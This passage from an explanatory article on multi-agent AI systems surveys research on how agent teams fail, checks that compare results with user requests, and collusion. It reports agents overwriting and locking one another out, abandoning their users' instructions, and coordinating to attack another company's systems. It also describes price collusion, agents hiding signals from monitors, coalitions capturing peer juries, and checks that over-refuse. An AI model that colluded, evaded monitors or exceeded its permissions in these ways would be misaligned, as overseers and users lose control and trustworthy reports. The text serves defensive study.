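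To train the steering agent, Shen and colleagues stopped earlier runs partway through, tried several interventions at the same point, and compared the outcomes with those of runs without an intervention. The agent learned from these comparisons when an intervention could change the outcome and which interventions improved it.

The five-role system divided the search among specialized agents. It was tested on seven sets of questions, and its answers were scored out of 100 by how well their words matched the reference answer.

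| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single agent, no steering | 42.7 |
| Single agent, untrained steering | 44.5 |
| Single agent, trained steering | 49.4 |
| Five roles, no steering | 42.5 |
| Five roles, untrained steering at every handover | 35.3 |
| Five roles, trained steering at every handover | 47.8 |

Without training, intervening at every handover lowered the five-role system's score by 7.1 points and increased the number of turns per task from 9.2 to 24.1. So a developer who simply tells another agent to keep the system on track may make it worse. With training, intervening instead raised the score by 5.3 points. The average rose by more than ten points on questions that connect several facts, but fell by 1.6 on questions that need only one.

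The five roles gave no advantage over a single agent, with or without trained steering. In the single-agent tests, steering during the work also did better than using the same model to plan beforehand (45.9 after training) or to check at the end (44.9). But the steering model was stronger than the models doing the work, so some of the benefit may come from its better ideas about the answers.

### Fourteen ways that agent teams fail

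Loss of constraints and goal drift also appear in the broader list of failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The team collected traces, the full records of what agents wrote and did, from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems. Expert annotators read 150 traces and grouped the failures they found, without starting from a fixed list of categories. Several annotators then labelled the same traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their final agreement was κ = 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

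A language model then applied the definitions to more than 1,600 traces. Its agreement with the human labels was lower, at κ = 0.77. The shares below are percentages of all the failures found, not of all runs:

| Group | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the agent's role | 1.5% |
| | Repeating completed steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
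| | Not recognizing when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation unexpectedly | 2.2% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.9% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Checking the result | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
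| | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |

Three of these failures concern the user's request most directly: disobeying the requirements, not asking for clarification and drifting from the task. Together they make up 26% of the failures. The two kinds of faulty checking account for another 17%, and some of those will have left a departure from the request uncaught. The other failures, such as repeating steps, mostly waste work.

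Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix ChatDev, the simulated software company. On a set of about 30 programs to write, clearer role instructions raised its success rate from 25.0% to 34.4%, or three more programs. Having the agents keep revising until a senior agent approved the result raised it from 25.0% to 40.6%, or five more programs. Most of the programs still failed with either change. On a set of easier coding problems, the two changes raised the rate from 89.6% to 90.3% and 91.5%, respectively.

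The shares reflect the models and frameworks of the time, and the model that labelled most of the traces may have mislabelled some. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different models can disagree about the cause of a failure even when given the same answer and definitions.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the list to agents that work for different people and keep their own private information. Three of the 14 failures (repeating steps, losing the history and restarting the conversation) don't apply there because they require a shared process. Other failures take on a different meaning because an act that is faithful to one person may harm another.

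*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) instead classifies failures by where a constraint stopped governing the agents' behavior. For example, "do not delete outside auth" (a folder of login code) may become "clean up irrelevant files" in an agent's memory, or permission to inspect a file may become permission to edit it when one agent delegates to another. This classification is more useful for repairs because developers can see which part of the system to change.

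### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In all these cases, the agents could in principle satisfy the request together. Anthropic tested what happens when they can't. It gave three copies of a model access to the same server and told each to migrate the same Python program to a different language. It didn't tell the agents about one another. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model, and each run lasted four hours.

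The agents soon noticed that something was undoing their work and assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They overwrote one another's versions, shut down one another's programs and in some runs locked the others out. But agents sometimes worked out that the others simply had different instructions. They then apologized, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to intervene.

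With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, which Anthropic defines as all three agents agreeing to a resolution. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. According to a blog post from the company Hyrax, 61% of Sonnet 4.6 runs and 60% of Opus 4.6 runs ended by force. Some Mythos agents, however, locked the others out first and reversed it later.

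Agents can reach a truce without giving their users what they wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest over which language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust, and the losers then abandoned their users' instructions. Nobody had authorized the agents to settle the question that way. When instructions are incompatible, a better agent can limit the damage, but only the people who gave the instructions can decide which to drop.

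The experiment provides little evidence about how often agents that serve one user will conflict, because those agents normally share a goal, have information about one another and have an orchestrator that can settle disputes. But a single request can still produce incompatible instructions. If only the flight agent is told that the researcher has raised her spending limit, the hotel agent will keep rejecting combinations that the flight agent accepts. The program can resolve that conflict by giving both agents the current list. But if she has asked for a direct flight home on Thursday and there isn't one, no agent should choose for her which requirement to relax.

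### Checking the result against the request

The last check should compare the actual result with the user's own words, because an orchestrator that dropped a constraint will also leave it out of its summary. For the trip, it could work as follows:

1. Before paying, take the current list of requirements and the quotation behind each one. Reread the user's messages for anything that the list leaves out.
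2. Compare each requirement with the itinerary itself and not with an agent's description of it. Use a program for dates, prices and other exact values, and a model for requirements such as "somewhere quiet".
3. Look for things that nobody requested, such as a rental car.
4. If a requirement fails, return the work once, naming the requirement and the evidence.
5. If it fails again, stop and go back to the user.

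Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, tested a similar design. An orchestrator quotes each requirement from the request and translates it into a condition that a program can check. The program confirms that the quotation is genuine and later tests the final decision against the condition. With Qwen3-8B, this design caught 78.7% of decisions that violated a requirement, compared with 59.0% for a language model checking the same cases. Many of those cases involved deliberate tampering, so the rates may differ in ordinary use.

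The program can only check conditions that the orchestrator wrote down correctly. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues supplied a perfect list, the remaining violations disappeared. With the orchestrators' own lists and no tampering, two other models violated requirements more often than with an ordinary structured handover, in 11.1% of cases instead of 2.8% and 16.7% instead of 8.3%. The researchers didn't test whether these differences were significant. Stricter checks on the list blocked the attacks they were designed for, but they also refused 11–46% of ordinary requests, depending on the model, which would send users far too many unnecessary questions.

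The system should therefore go back to the user only when she has something to decide. That happens when two requirements conflict, when none of the options meets a requirement, or when the next action is hard to undo and she hasn't approved it. It should then show her the choice: "The only flight home on Thursday brings the total to €1,260. Staying until Friday costs €1,090. Which do you prefer?"

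### Testing with dropped and changed constraints

A developer can test for these failures by altering constraints on purpose:

- Choose constraints that change the result. Make the cheapest trip one that returns on Friday, for instance. If the cheapest trip already returns on Thursday, a system that has forgotten the constraint will still appear to obey it.
- Delete one constraint from the orchestrator's first brief. Count how often the final result violates it, and how often a later agent or the final check catches the omission.
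- Replace "must be home on Thursday" with "would prefer to be home on Thursday" in one handover. A search for the word "Thursday" will find nothing wrong, so this tests whether the check compares meanings.
- Change a requirement after the agents have started. Record which agents still use the old value.
- Give one agent a narrow role, such as cutting costs, and include an option that serves this role but spoils the trip.
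- Include requests that the system can fulfil without help, and count how many it blocks or sends back to the user.
- Give the single-agent baseline the same final check.

The developer should save the handovers and intermediate actions as well as the results. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), agents had to contact only people who met certain conditions, while simulated messages pressed them for more. In all 15 runs, an agent made at least one search that left out an authorized restriction, but it contacted someone outside the permitted group in only two. A test of final actions alone would have shown a failure rate of 13% and missed the overly broad searches in the other 13 runs.

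If no serious violation occurs in 50 runs, the true rate could still be almost 6%, more than twice the rate Xu and colleagues found with one level of supervisors. The developer should keep the check before each payment, deletion or other action that is hard to reverse, even if the test finds no violations.

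## Guarding against agents that collude

A final check protects the researcher only if the agent making it will object to mistakes. Suppose the booking agent picks a Friday morning flight and the verifier approves it, although the researcher must be home on Thursday night. The verifier may have independently made the same mistake (a shared error) or accepted the flight because a peer chose it (conformity). Or approval may serve an objective both agents share, such as closing as many tasks as possible. This would be collusion, in which agents coordinate to serve their own objectives against the interest of the user or overseer. Such an objective can come from the agents' instructions or training, and collusion can occur without anyone intending it.

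### Why a verifier doesn't object

All three causes produce the same word, "approved", so a developer can't identify the cause from one approval. Rerunning the case with one change can help:

- **Shared error or conformity:** Have a fresh copy of the verifier work out the latest return date without seeing the booking. If it again accepts Friday, it shares the error. If it now answers Thursday, the booking probably swayed it.
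- **Shared error or collusion:** Put the user's message about Thursday next to the booking. A verifier that made an honest mistake should now object, while a colluding one still has a reason to approve.
- **Conformity or collusion:** Keep the booking and the messages, but change the instructions so that approval no longer serves the verifier's objective. A conforming verifier should still agree, while a colluding one should start to object.

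These are tendencies, so the developer needs to try many cases. Several causes can operate at once. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes a further test in which the developer tells the agent in some runs that it is being evaluated and in others that nobody is monitoring it. If the agent approves more bad bookings when it believes it is unobserved, a shared error is an unlikely explanation.

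A developer who has only the finished results and can't rerun the agents can't separate the causes. Even a full transcript may not be enough. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) points out that agents can hide information in ordinary-looking text, so a monitor that reads only the conversation can in principle always be fooled. The evidence may also be spread across several conversations. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) gives the example of a professor's agent that received several requests about the professor's availability. Each request was plausible, so the agent couldn't tell that the senders were colluding.

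Conversely, agents that aren't colluding can look as if they are. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a workspace. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Someone who saw only the agents' messages might suspect a cover-up, but the agents had nothing to gain from the story.

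### A price cartel without a private channel

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which agents did have something to gain from colluding. Three to eight agents played a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product compete by setting prices. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and aimed to maximize its own profit. In the textbook version, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until almost no profit remains.

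When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they quickly began colluding. In the first round, one warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on price floors. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

Matching prices alone don't prove collusion. Sellers in full competition would also end up at the same price, just above cost, and copies of one model may pick the same number independently. Anthropic interprets the matching as collusion but doesn't report how far above cost the prices were, which would be better evidence.

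A simple calculation shows why sellers don't need to talk. Suppose n sellers charge the same high price and split a total profit of π each round. If one undercuts the rest slightly, it takes nearly all of π once, but the others then cut their prices and the profit disappears. If the game continues after each round with probability d, keeping the high price is worth π/n now and the same amount in every later round, or π / (n(1 − d)) in total. Undercutting doesn't pay when this is at least π, which means

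d ≥ 1 − 1/n

For three sellers to sustain collusion, the game must have at least a 67% chance of continuing after each round. For eight sellers, the minimum is 88%. Each seller only needs to see the others' prices and expect them to respond.

Economists call this tacit collusion, and it can happen outside experiments. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted an older kind of pricing software, which didn't use language models. In local markets with two or three sellers, margins rose by roughly 36%, although the programs had no explicit way to communicate. Reid and colleagues warn that tacit collusion is hard to prove afterwards.

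#### Which lessons apply to verifiers

Two coding agents that review each other's changes are in a similar position to the sellers. If each is told to get as many changes approved as possible, each benefits when the other is lenient. They can see each other's verdicts and will review each other again, so an agent that approves everything may receive easy approvals in return, without either proposing a deal. Removing their chat channel wouldn't prevent this, just as it didn't stop the sellers from matching prices.

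But the sellers, unlike most verifiers, had a profit goal. A verifier that has to find errors and gains nothing when the writer succeeds has no equivalent reason to collude. It also can't trade favors if the program starts a fresh copy for each job, because d is then zero. The experiment suggests that a developer should check what each agent gains from an approval and whether the same agents will keep judging one another, but it doesn't show that verifiers will collude whenever they can communicate.

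### When a group behaves worse than its members

A group can also go wrong without any agent trying to protect another. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. Ten of the twelve tasks were to write a business proposal, such as a plan to increase a bank's profits, and were based on cases in which US federal agencies had penalized companies. The other two were software tasks in which the business goal conflicted with an ethical goal. In one of them, the articles likely to attract the most views tended to contain misinformation.

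With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams served the business goal better than single agents did but followed Anthropic's published principles for its models less closely. On the ten proposals, the teams scored 0.48 lower on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.55 higher on business. Single agents refused more often, which counts as ethical, but this explained only about 22% of the ethics gap. Human raters who didn't know who had written the proposals also scored the teams lower on ethics, at 0.38 compared with 0.72.

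The records suggest two reasons. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did them without considering the ethics of the whole plan. And when an agent did raise a concern, the others often ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. In one of the software runs, an agent proposed a method that maximized misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had built a more balanced method, but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. Shen, Zhu and colleagues conclude that a reviewer can create "the appearance of oversight without its substance". They report that adding reviews alone didn't close the gap.

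The size of the gap depends on the model. With Opus 4.5, it shrank to 0.045 on the proposals and almost vanished on a sepsis treatment task, but it didn't shrink on the news task. There was no consistent gap with OpenAI's models, although GPT-4.1's ethics scores were low whether it worked alone or in a team. A developer therefore can't assume that a team will behave like its members, and has to test the team itself.

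#### Peers as a reason to continue

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reviews three incidents for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems. In the most serious, OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately on security tests, but they coordinated and attacked another company's systems. In their written reasoning, they cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue. In another, the UK AI Security Institute found that copies of Claude Mythos 5 had coordinated across test runs that were meant to be independent. The third was a hacking campaign directed by people, so it provides less evidence about what agents do by themselves.

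In these cases, agreement between agents left an error uncorrected and also seems to have made bad behavior look acceptable. Anderson found no evidence that any agent in the OpenAI incident had tried to report or stop the others.

Anderson cautions that the agents probably wouldn't have found one another unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers' conduct may have given them a justification for what they would have done anyway. Anderson also notes that the tests ran without the usual monitoring and that it isn't clear how much safety training the models had received. Outside investigations were still under way when Anderson wrote in August 2026.

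#### How far bad ideas spread

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled experiment on how easily one agent can win over others. Six agents shared a coding project, and one of them had instructions to promote a belief, such as the importance of protecting whales or the supremacy of AI over people. The researchers counted another agent as converted if its memory file clearly advocated the belief at the end.

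Harmful beliefs spread less than harmless ones. The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. It also spread little when the first agent could contact only one other agent, which then had to pass it on. The simplest defense, a brief warning about such ideas in the agents' instructions, was the most effective and made them almost completely immune.

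The researchers also had agents meet in pairs and then forget the conversation, except for what they had saved in files. If an agent with a belief converts each agent it meets with probability p, the belief keeps spreading only if each convert meets more than 1/p others. That means more than five others if p is 20%, and more than 100 if a warning lowers p to 1%. Even when a belief kept spreading, it often changed as agents reworded it. For example, a claim that AI depends on American technology turned into a remark about the type of computer the agents ran on.

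Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. Anderson agrees that such spread is easy to limit at present, but adds that the ideas that would arise and spread among real agents may be hard to simulate. The warning worked against a creed that one agent openly promoted, but nobody has shown that it would work as well when an agent just sees its peers taking a forbidden shortcut.

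### Letting agents police one another

In most of these cases, no agent reported the others. Google DeepMind tested what happens when agents have a way to report each other. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) describes the study, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, which DeepMind published on December 4, 2026. In it, 100 agents, most running on Gemini 4 models, worked on 71 mathematical conjectures and added their proofs to a shared library. The conjectures were written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof. Some of the agents cheated. The researchers ran more than 200 simulations under 37 sets of conditions.

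About 44–50% of the proofs in the library were fraudulent when the agents had no means of enforcement. When agents could report one another and juries of their peers could impose penalties, the community withdrew every fraudulent proof and expelled every agent that had submitted one, without penalizing any honest agents in those tests. Nobody had specifically told the agents to monitor one another.

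When about half the agents colluded, they could take over the peer juries and use them to remove honest members. Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted this better.

We can see why half is a dangerous share by supposing that a program draws each jury at random and that the coalition always votes together. The chance that it controls a jury then follows from Condorcet's formula for majority votes:

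| Coalition's share of all agents | Jury of 5 | Jury of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% |

Larger juries protect against a coalition with less than half the agents, but they help a coalition with more than half. Expelling honest agents can also make further expulsions easier. If a coalition of 50 in a community of 100 expels ten honest agents, its share rises to 56%, and it will control most of the later juries.

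This approach suits formal mathematics unusually well because a juror can have a computer check the disputed proof. Jurors deciding whether a hotel is quiet enough for the researcher would have only their own judgment, and they might all be wrong.

Asking agents to look for cheats also has a cost when there are none. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), groups of agents chose chess moves together, sometimes with an impostor among them. The scores are in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn:

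| | No impostor | One impostor |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | +198 | −116 |
| Agents warned about impostors | +46.5 | +72 |

A warning improved the result by 188 centipawns when there was an impostor and worsened it by about 152 when there wasn't. On these figures, a warning helps on average only if an impostor is present at least 45% of the time. Suspicious agents accused honest peers and deliberated about whom to trust instead of which moves to make. In one game without an impostor, three agents unanimously accused a weaker player of deception. In DeepMind's result, by contrast, no honest agents were penalized. This is perhaps because a computer can check a proof, while a weak chess move looks much like a deliberately bad one.

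### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Checking against evidence from outside the group is the safeguard with the best support. It made fraud detectable in DeepMind's study, and in earlier tests of fact-checking it improved accuracy more than adding a second agent did. It also works against all three causes of a failed check, as long as the agents can't alter the evidence. In the AI Village, an agent had created the file that "proved" the contact list existed. The program should therefore fetch the evidence itself instead of accepting an agent's copy.

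The case for separate incentives rests more on reasoning than on experiments, since Anthropic's sellers all had the same profit goal and there was no comparison group. A verifier's instructions should reward accurate verdicts, not finished jobs. Training matters too. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would increasingly train agents to coordinate instead of assigning them fixed roles. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator was an important reason its agents deferred to others in the 2026 incident.

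MARCH, the training method described earlier, is designed to reduce hallucination, but it also gives agents an incentive to agree, because it rewards the Solver and the Checker when their numbers match, even if those numbers are wrong. Its blind check also guards against collusion by making it harder for them to match without reading the documents.

Limiting communication helps, but the pricing game shows it isn't enough. Reid and colleagues recommend having agents fill in fixed fields instead of writing freely, which leaves fewer ways to coordinate. A program can also paraphrase messages before passing them on, which blocks many hidden signals but not all. These limits can also block useful information, since an agent with a decisive fact may have no field to put it in.

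Records let someone find a pattern that can't be seen in any single message, such as two agents that never reject each other's work, but they don't prevent collusion. The agents and their owners must not control the records. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) simulated ten agents belonging to three organizations, one of which deleted its own agents' offenses from the log it held. The system withstood this because the other organizations decided on those agents' entries and supplied the proof when someone reported an offense.

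Using a verifier from another model family is easy and can reduce shared errors, though less than one might hope. It may also slow the spread of bad behavior, since models differed so much in Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests. Anderson recommends using a different model family for monitors. But nobody has shown that this prevents collusion, and the agents that searched for the imaginary contact list came from different companies.

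#### Why one more AI judge may not be enough

Suppose a verifier misses 30% of bad results, and the developer adds a second that also misses 30%. Together they would miss only 9% if their errors were independent, and more if their errors were correlated. If the second verifier colludes with the first or always defers to it, the pair still misses 30%, even though the second approval looks like confirmation.

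Adding another judge can make misconduct harder to find if developers use its verdicts in training. Anderson argues that as long as bad behavior earns a high reward, agents will learn to do it more subtly or hide it from the judge. Reid and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep safety monitors' scores out of agents' rewards.

A more specialized monitor reads a model's internal activity instead of its words. Early results suggested that such monitors could detect collusion almost perfectly, but *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* explains that a monitor could score well just by recognizing that an agent had been told to collude, whether or not it obeyed. When the researchers included agents that refused the instruction, the task became harder, and one monitor caught only 45% of collusion attempts when set to raise false alarms in 1% of innocent cases.

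At that false alarm rate, most alerts would be wrong if collusion is rare. If 100 of 100,000 conversations involve collusion, this monitor would catch 45 of them and raise 999 false alarms, so about 4% of its alerts would be correct. A person spending five minutes on each alert would need 87 hours to read them all.

#### What human reviewers can handle

A person outside the system has no stake in the agents' approvals and can stop the work if given the authority. But people tire, and they come to trust a system that is usually right. Reid and colleagues recommend sending reviewers only the actions that are risky or hard to undo, and slowing the agents down when the review queue gets too long. For the trip, a person would approve the payment but not every search.

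They also recommend testing the reviewers with planted errors, both at the normal pace and with plenty of time. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 errors when they have time but only nine during an ordinary day, they know what to look for but have too much work. Adding another AI judge that sends them more alerts would make the problem worse.
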